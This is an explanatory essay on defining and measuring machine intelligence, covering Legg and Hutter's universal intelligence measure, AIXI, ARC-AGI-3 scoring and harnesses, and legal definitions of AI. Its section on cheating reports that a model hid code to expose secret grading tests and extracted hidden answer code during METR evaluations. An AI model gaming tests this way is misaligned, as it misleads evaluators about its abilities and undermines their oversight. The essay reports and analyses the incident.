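There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Equal weights would also keep the score from distinguishing between methods of solving problems, since the "no free lunch" theorem says all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Some critics concluded from this theorem that universal intelligence was impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it does not apply to their measure, because they weight environments unequally.

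The weights come from Occam's razor. Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, followed by 58. Legg and Hutter argue that 10 is the intelligent answer because it follows from the simpler rule. They want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations.

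To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of random digits has a high complexity, because usually no program for it is much shorter than the string itself. The complexity of an environment μ is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and its weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

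Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ whose total reward is at most 1.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 bits | 0.125 | 1 | 0.2 |

The two scores are

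specialist: 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.125

generalist: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.45.

The specialist is perfect in environment C, but the generalist earns more than twice as much from environment A alone. In practice the weights can differ far more. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, playing chess perfectly would add less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ to an agent's score.

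A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine an intricately structured environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They still assign it a low weight, because Occam's razor concerns how complicated an explanation is, not how hard it is to get a reward.

### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some simple agents. Among agents that aren't trying to fail, one that acts at random comes last, because it can't exploit any pattern. Deep Blue also scores very low, since it does well only in chess. A simple learner ranks above both. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. 90% of the time, it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This learner would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of other environments.

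A better memory raises the score further. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only when it does the opposite of what it did last time. A learner that remembers the last two rounds discovers this, but the simple learner never does, because its table leaves out its previous action.

Planning helps too. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide or climb it. Resting at step *k* gives a reward of 2^(−*k*−4). Climbing gives no reward, but the agent slides down on the next step, and sliding down at step *k* gives 2^(−*k*). An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total. An agent that climbs whenever it can collects ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which adds up to ⅓. A learner that considers only the next reward will usually rest, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb.

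AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, ranks highest. It starts by giving every computable environment it could be in a probability proportional to 2^(−K), then rules out or downgrades those that don't fit what it has seen. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the remaining environments. For example, suppose AIXI plays the game with the $10 notes, and describing the rule "yes wins the note, except in round thirteen" takes 10 more bits than describing "yes wins the note". AIXI then considers the simpler rule 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable, and still does after yes has won the first twelve notes.

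AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence by construction, since it maximises the same weighted sum that the formula measures. It can still be worse than a specialist at a particular job. To drive a car, for example, it would have to learn about roads and collisions from its own experience. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's self-driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

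It is unclear where people belong in this ranking. Legg and Hutter expect them to do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. They suggest that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning programs.

### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the reference machine, the theoretical computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter point out that any reference machine can run programs written for another if it also receives a translation program. Changing the machine therefore changes K by at most the length of the translation program, which is usually unimportant when K is large. But the formula uses 2^(−K), so a translation program of 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

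Suppose another machine gives environment C in the table a complexity of 1 bit and environment A a complexity of 3 bits. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist scores 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so their order reverses even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen, but expected it to make little difference to highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Eight years later, Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the problem was much worse. They start with any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and design a reference machine that gives a very high weight to one environment. This environment behaves like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, it never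 receives any reward again.

In one version of this design, an AIXI that uses the machine starts about 99% certain that the threat is real. It then expects a reward of at most about 0.01 from deviating, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from following it. It never discovers that the threat is false, because it would have to deviate to find out. Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a sequence of zeros and ones, where AIXI does worse than random guessing if the policy gets only every third digit right.

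On an ordinary reference machine, this timid AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. The measure can also give the wrong agent a higher score. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where the first action an ordinary AIXI takes leads to no reward forever, while any other first action leads to the full reward. They also show that every computable policy, even doing nothing, is nearly optimal on some machine. They conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

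Prediction alone does not have this problem. A program that predicts tomorrow's weather observes the weather regardless of what it predicted, so a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of additional mistakes. But an agent learns only about the actions it takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that AIXI cannot have a general guarantee like the one for prediction, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad choice of weights can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

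Ranking agents across all computable environments requires weighting the environments. Without weights, one agent could be called better than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens. For any two agents that act differently, some environment leads to the first situation in which they differ, then gives one agent full reward and the other none. Another environment does the reverse.

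Researchers have looked for a "natural" reference machine that would settle the matter. Markus Müller tried weighting each machine by how easily other machines can simulate it, but found that no stable set of weights exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that need short translation programs to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that somebody must still choose the standard. The condition is also weak, because a machine of the kind that produced the timid AIXI needs only about 7 additional bits to run programs written for an ordinary machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives only a partial answer, which is that any class of machines with special advantages for prediction would have to exclude arbitrary weights.

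Some critics reject the weights for a different reason. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions in a wide range of environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. Even if simple explanations are preferable, it does not obviously follow that success in a simple environment should count for more than success in a complicated one, such as a hospital.

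### Whether one reward can express every goal

Legg and Hutter concede that rewards do not come from the outside world. When people burn themselves, the pain comes from inside them. But an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. A more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observed the environment and rewarded the agent. For simplicity, they make the goal system part of the environment.

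Two environments can have the same physics but reward different things, so the formula sums over goals as well as surroundings. Of these, the one whose goal takes fewer bits to describe has more weight. "Turn the light on" will usually count for more than "make the patients comfortable".

The formula also measures only how well an agent pursues the rewards it receives. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible. It gets the lowest possible score, although minimizing reward is just as hard as maximizing it. Like the mouse that always ran away from the cheese, this agent is very good at pursuing the opposite goal.

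A single number can't represent some preferences. If no amount of money would persuade someone to accept even the smallest additional risk of death, their preferences violate the continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so no utility function or total of rewards can represent them.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI by replacing the total reward with a utility for the agent's whole history, and allows environments that produce only observations. The utility must be continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future must make very little difference to it. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, suppose a button is worth 1 − 1/*n* if the agent presses it on day *n*, and nothing if the agent never presses it. Whichever day the agent chooses, pressing a day later would be worth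 more, so no policy is best.

Most ordinary tasks don't have these difficulties. A tester can give a reward when the agent wins a game or solves a puzzle, and the reward can depend on everything the agent has done so far. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) suggests that the framework covers practically any problem, from playing chess to writing a prize-winning novel. To reward the novel, though, someone would have to judge its quality.

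### Attempts at a practical test

Nobody can compute an agent's exact universal intelligence, because nobody can compute K in general. To find the shortest program that produces something, one would have to run all the shorter programs and check that none produces it. Some of these programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. AIXI is incomputable for the same reason.

Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not be a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians check for many common ones. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that would pass them all and so count as random. Legg and Hutter would keep the ideal definition and look for better tests.

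One way to make the complexity computable is to count a program's running time as well as its length. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests rewriting the definition this way, using weights called the Speed Prior. José Hernández-Orallo had already used a similar idea in the C-Test of 1998, which resembles part of an IQ test but gives each question a calculated complexity. Continuing the sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m) has a complexity of 9, and continuing c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (the answer is d) has a complexity of 14. People who took the test got plausible results. But the questions only require prediction, so the test doesn't show whether someone can explore an unfamiliar environment or plan a series of actions. The calculations also take a lot of computing power, and finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs.

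*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an interactive test for any person, animal or machine, however slow or fast. An examiner can stop the test at any time, but a longer test gives a more accurate estimate of intelligence. Legg and Veness adopted the proposal's convention that an agent acting at random should score zero.

Their own test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, avoids computing K by generating environments at random. They write each program symbol by symbol until a symbol that marks the end comes up. Longer programs are less likely to come up, so the sampling itself favours simple environments. The estimate is then just the agent's average reward,

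AIQ(π) = (1/N) × (total reward in environment 1 + … + total reward in environment N).

The reference machine is BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. Legg and Veness added an instruction for random events and discarded programs that ran for too long or didn't use the agent's actions. Each environment gives rewards between −100 and +100. They ran every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent can't score well just because an environment happens to give high rewards.

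They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. After 100,000 steps per environment, the agents ranked in the expected order. The random agent scored zero. An agent that tracked only the average reward for each action scored higher, and three versions of Q-learning, a simple method that learns how much reward each action leads to in each situation, scored higher still. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest, but it did not when the agents had less time to learn. Its score also rose when it did more planning.

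Legg and Veness repeated the test with several small changes to the reference machine, such as a different number of available symbols, and got qualitatively the same results. This is somewhat reassuring given the theoretical worst cases, but they tried only one basic machine. They also judged the test by whether it ranked the agents as they expected, which can't show that the ranking is right. The very short programs they sampled produced dull environments, and many programs of about 30 symbols produced environments they couldn't understand.

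In related tests, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with algorithms in small environments with 3, 6 or 9 states. The people did no better than a simple version of Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect this is because the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. If so, the result supports Legg and Hutter's guess about human scores. But it also shows how much the choice of environments matters, since the same people could do things Q-learning could not, such as drive a car and understand the test instructions.

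*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes Legg and Hutter's score as a formal measure of machine intelligence, with AIXI as its upper limit. It argues that algorithms approximating AIXI, though impractical, suggest that a machine's score can in principle keep improving with more computation and data.

### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept the basic idea behind the formula. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But they hold that reducing this capacity to a single number always requires arbitrary choices.

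To produce a single score, an observer would have to divide all possible tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, measure performance on each and combine the results. If one model for doing this gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think more careful work would not fix this, because there is no correct list of task types to discover.

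Using human abilities as the standard doesn't help, because people are specialised too. Their plans would fail almost at once in interstellar space, deep under the sea or inside the Earth's crust. They can't sense electric fields in water, or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that dismissing a self-driving car because it can't play chess is like a dolphin dismissing people for being poor at what dolphins do. They accept that people have a much broader range of abilities than a chess program, by almost any plausible standard, but they reject the idea that every intelligent being can be placed on a single line from less to more intelligent.

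They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, sometimes within the same domain. If so, a single absurd mistake is poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for an optical illusion is poor evidence that a person lacks it.

A defender of Legg and Hutter's measure can reply that it needs no list of task types and does not favour human abilities, because it includes every computable environment and derives its weights from one general principle. This answers the complaint about human bias, but not the one about arbitrary choices. Model X and Model Y could be the same formula with two different reference machines, and Leike and Hutter have shown how much the results can differ.

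A better defence is that a number can be useful even if its weights are a matter of choice. Statisticians measure inflation by averaging price changes, weighting each product by how much households spend on it. A pensioner and a student buy different things, so no set of weights is right for everyone, but people can still learn something from a published figure with known weights. Legg and Veness consider a similar approach, in which the reference machine resembles the real world so closely that each challenge is as likely in the test as in life. Such a machine would be very hard to build, and somebody would have to decide whose life it should resemble. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept such a score, since they say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

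The choice of weights also matters less for some comparisons than for others. If one agent did better than another in all three environments in the table, it would have the higher score whatever the environments' complexities. No agent does better than another in every computable environment, but one might often do better in all the tasks that a particular observer cares about.

If agents that do well at one task tend to do well at the others, most reasonable ways of weighting the tasks will rank the agents about the same. Legg and Hutter report wide agreement that standard intelligence tests, properly used, all measure roughly the same thing in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that even human abilities are so unified, and point out that the pattern is much weaker across species. For example, a bat is better than people at interpreting sonar but at little else. They expect machines,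 which share neither our evolution nor our biology, to differ from us even more. If they are right, forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly design ever more intelligent successors, would need to specify which abilities are supposed to grow exponentially and how to measure them.

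## Testing current AI systems against the definition

Nobody can test an AI system on every ability, so test designers have to choose which ones to test. To measure how well a system perceives its situation and pursues an objective, they need an environment that responds to its actions, an objective to score the system against, and tasks unfamiliar enough that it can't solve them by recall alone.

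Many well-known tests have no environment that responds to what the system does. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, consists of about 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists. The questions are unrelated, and the system's answers don't change what it sees next. Such an exam can reveal a great deal about knowledge and reasoning, but not whether a system would notice that it lacked information and look for it.

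*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a similar contrast between two tests that use images. In visual question answering, the system has a fixed view. In embodied question answering, it might have to search a house to find out which room the blue couch is in.

The same model can do well on static tests and badly on interactive ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, runs three ARC-AGI tests. ARC-AGI-1 is Chollet's original set of static puzzles on coloured grids, ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3 is interactive. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first, 88.3% on the second and 30.16% on the third, at the same setting each time.

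Interaction may not explain the whole difference, because developers have had longer to train their models on puzzles like the static ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives some evidence that this has happened. The static puzzles represent each colour by a number. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the prompt had not included this code or mentioned ARC-AGI.

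Interactive tests can also use familiar tasks. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a system can operate ordinary computer programs. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% and takes about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These results are useful to anyone who wants office work done, but the models have presumably seen a great deal about such programs in training.

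### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A language model receives this grid as text. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, select a cell or undo the last move. The grid changes only in response to the player, so the player can think for as long as they like.

Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the coloured shapes represent or how to win. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise cover only how to reply. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then carry out a plan. In most tests the observer has to identify the objective, but here the observer already knows it and the agent has to discover it.

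The designers tried to make stored knowledge as useless as possible. The games rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and bounce off each other. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions like green for "go". To check that two games were different, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. The designers also keep 110 games private and deliberately made them unlike the 25 public ones.

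The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person completed a level in *h* actions and the AI needed *a*, the AI's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)².

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. ARC Prize stops any attempt that goes on longer than that. An AI that needs fewer actions than the person can earn slightly more than full marks for the level, but not for the game. Later levels count for more, because they require the player to combine what the earlier ones taught. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. An AI that completed only the first three levels, with twice as many actions as a person, would therefore score

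(1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 0.25 = 10%.

Counting actions penalises blind trial and error, but not the time a system spends calculating between actions. A system that calculates for an hour before each move can get the same score as one that finds the answer immediately.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

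AI systems began far below that and improved within six months. The best scores on the private games, using a minimal interface that is much the same for every company's models, were:

| 2026 | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March figure comes from a version of the paper that ARC Prize revised in April. In late October, the news site EconoTimes still reported Astra's score on this interface as 62.7%.

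Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement is general without knowing what the companies used for training. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic had not explained the rise in July and suggested that targeted training was a plausible cause. If a company trained a model on thousands of similar games, the private games would be less new to it than they were to the people tested at ARC Prize's centre. Under Chollet's definition, the same score would then indicate less intelligence.

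### The model and its harness

Astra's other score is 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task.

In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI investigated harnesses and found that the official one discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised a long history instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

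ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
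| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. On the Standard harness, it also scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness doesn't discard.

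Both of Astra's headline scores are correct, but they are for different agents. The 99.9% score applies if the memory system counts as part of the agent. For comparing models from different companies, 62.7% is the better figure because the Standard harness treats them all alike. TNW admits that its own coverage, like many other reports, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

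Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports many researchers' complaint that the higher score relied on proprietary software unavailable to rival developers. This is a good reason not to rank Astra's 99.9% against rivals' scores on the Standard harness, but a weaker reason to dismiss the score itself. The human testers also remembered their reasoning from a moment earlier, and a test that repeatedly erases an agent's reasoning partly measures how well it copes with that loss.

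Some harnesses supply much more than memory. ARC Prize built one that contained as much human knowledge of the public games as possible, and its score is listed as 95.3% on the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. A team at Duke University developed another harness using three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The 97.1% depends heavily on the work of the people who prepared the system, as the answers of Block's machine do. At the launch, ARC Prize cited such results as a reason to exclude harnesses from its official scores. It now reports scores for both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which handles memory and adds no strategies for the games.

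With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, but found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

Astra does less well if efficiency includes money. Its best run cost $18,817 for the 55 private games in that part of the test, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

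### When cheating counts as success

ARC-AGI-3 defines what counts as winning, and a player can hardly win in any other way. In more realistic tests, a system may get a high score without doing the task.

The nonprofit METR measures AI systems by their time horizon. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon is not how long a system can keep running.

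METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code it had hidden there to reveal the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts.

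| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It usually counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours.

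The choice depends on whose objective the observer uses. The testers wanted working software produced within the rules, so by their objective a stolen answer is a failure. If the objective is to get the highest score, stealing the answer is a success, and perhaps an impressive one, because Sol would have accurately perceived its situation, including a weakness the testers had missed, and acted on it. Russell and Norvig's cleaning robot did much the same when it fetched dirt to clean up again.

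Neither choice measures how well Sol can do the tasks honestly. Sol might have completed them without cheating, so counting the attempts as failures may underestimate its ability, while counting them as successes may overestimate it. Leaving out the attempts seems fairer, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year. METR judged from Sol's other results and the long-term trend that its abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

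METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a clearer statement of the objective might have changed the scores.

### Whether language models use the abilities they have

Sol put considerable effort into getting a good score. Other models have made less effort than they could, like the bright child who ticked boxes at random. Measures of goal-directedness such as MacDermott and colleagues' estimate how well a goal explains a system's behaviour, but an agent that lacks a necessary skill may look aimless however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The score is

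(actual result − result of random choices) / (result with full use of abilities − result of random choices).

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from three, four or five that are each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings vary randomly around the true height, with a standard deviation of 10%. A single reading of a 10 cm block is therefore typically off by about 1 cm, while averaging 25 readings typically reduces the error to about 2 mm.

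Everitt and colleagues first asked a model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose this builder's towers average 17 cm, random towers average 15 cm and the model's towers average 16 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds as well as its measurements allow.

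Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the hardest version, the model had to measure the blocks, find a good arrangement and build it, while the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got three readings above 10 cm, larger than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but took no more and built a poor pair of towers.

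Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouraged model still performed well below its ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score.

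The low scores have other possible explanations. A model may be able to do each part of a task but not see how to combine them, though Everitt and colleagues read the records and found that the models nearly always had the right idea. Developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly and keep their answers short. A model that took one reading per block might then have been pursuing those objectives quite well. All eight models are now old, and the experiments left out models that reason at length before acting, because those models often made up the environment's replies. The exact scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems.

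Later research looks inside the model to find out why it fails. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way to a goal square on a grid. All its moves were optimal on grids without inner walls, but in mazes only 67% were. A useless key placed on the grid also distracted the model, which picked it up in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having.

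They then trained a second program to reconstruct the grid from the first model's internal activity. The reconstructions showed roughly where the model and the goal were, but not the exact positions of the walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests many of the mistakes came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

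The evidence is suggestive at best. More than one of the four possible moves often leads towards the goal, so some of the wrong moves would have fitted the reconstruction by chance. Overall, the real grid explained the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one. Changing the internal activity had no reliable effect on what the model did, so the reconstruction may not show the information the model used.

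Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found the opposite kind of failure. In similar grids, models often represented the relevant information more reliably than they acted on it, like the courier who checks the traffic camera and takes the bridge anyway. Okcu and colleagues add that their measurements alone do not identify the cause of each failure.

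An agent may also never obtain the information. *ACCORD* (2026) examines 30 failures on each of two tests, ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, and AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. In 8 of the ALFWorld failures and 11 of the AppWorld failures, the agent acted without first getting the information it needed. Some agents found the right file but guessed how its contents were arranged instead of opening it. Like the pedestrian who crosses without looking, these agents could have checked. A test that records only success or failure does not distinguish between these faults, though a developer would have to correct them in different ways.

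### Uncertainty, perception and time

Each of these tests covers only part of what the definition describes. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so once players have worked out the rules, they never have to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster, as the courier and the pedestrian did. Nothing happens while they think, so they don't have to decide when to stop thinking. ARC Prize says the games are tightly bounded in scope and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Partly for this reason, it does not claim that Astra has reached AGI.

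The games' designers also made perception easy so that the difficulty would lie in reasoning. The grid has no noise, though it may not show the full state of the game. Arghal and colleagues let their model see the whole grid because language models, including leading ones, had done badly and kept retracing their steps when they could see only part of it. Everitt and colleagues' blocks do test how a model handles unreliable readings, but only of one simple quantity.

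None of these tests separately scores the accuracy of an agent's expectations. Observers who treat prediction as half of intelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, would need such a score. They could ask the agent before each move how probable it considered various results, then grade its answers with a logarithmic scoring rule. Astra already does something similar without being asked. When ARC Prize let it write and run its own programs, it built one for a maze game that compared its predictions with what it then observed. It also keeps notes on positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact algebraic shorthand.

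Most of the games also take a person only a few minutes, so they provide little evidence of consistency of memory and intention over time, which Lassiter and Bent count as a separate dimension of being an agent. A longer test could show whether a system still pursues a goal several days after setting it, and whether it has learned anything in that time. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where the designers may not be able to describe a successful result in advance.

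## Writing the definition into law

METR could publish three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and explain why they differed, but an official deciding whether a law covers a program must answer yes or no, and the program's owner may challenge the answer in court. European and American officials started with wordings close to the textbook's definition of a rational agent, but several of their later definitions omit much of it.

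### From the best action to any output

In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked a group of outside experts, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, for advice. In *A definition of AI* (2018), the group called intelligence a vague concept and based its definition on rationality instead, citing Russell and Norvig's textbook. It defined AI systems as systems designed by humans that, given a complex goal, perceive their environment, interpret the data they collect, reason about it and decide "the best action(s) to take" to achieve the goal. In the group's example, a machine that keeps a floor clean has to work out from a camera's picture whether the floor is dirty, then choose between cleaning and standing still.

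The experts acknowledged that rationality is "not the only ingredient" in intelligence, though a significant one, and that real systems have too little time and computing power to always find the best action. Their final definition, from April 2019, still referred to goals, perception and choosing the best action, but added that a system can either use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model.

They were writing for readers who are not AI specialists, and the definition would have caused problems in a statute. Nobody could say how complex a goal must be to count as complex. A recruitment program that regularly picks the wrong candidates does not decide on the best action, so the definition would not cover it, even though the people it rejects are among those a law on AI is meant to protect.

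The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own definition in May 2019. Its members approved a revision in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 follows the revision closely.

| | Expert group (2018) | OECD (2019) | OECD (2023) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | Perceives its environment and interprets data | Not mentioned | Receives input | Receives input |
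| **Objective** | A complex goal that it is given | Defined by humans | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| **Choice of action** | Decides the best action | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Infers how to generate outputs, including content | Infers how to generate outputs, including content |
| **Autonomy** | Not mentioned | Varies | Varies from system to system | Required to some degree |
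| **Learning in use** | Optional | Not mentioned | Varies from system to system | Optional |

All four versions keep an objective, but perception is reduced to receiving input, which could be a typed number. The versions after the first drop the best action and don't require a system to act well. This makes sense for a law, since a system may do harm because it works badly. But the definition then only determines whether a program qualifies, without measuring how intelligent it is.

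The OECD added the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" because its 2019 wording seemed to require that a person had set the objective. According to the OECD, developers do not explicitly program the objectives of a language model like ChatGPT. The model acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. The OECD's other example is a self-driving car programmed to obey traffic rules. The car's implicit objective is to protect lives, though it does not "know" this.

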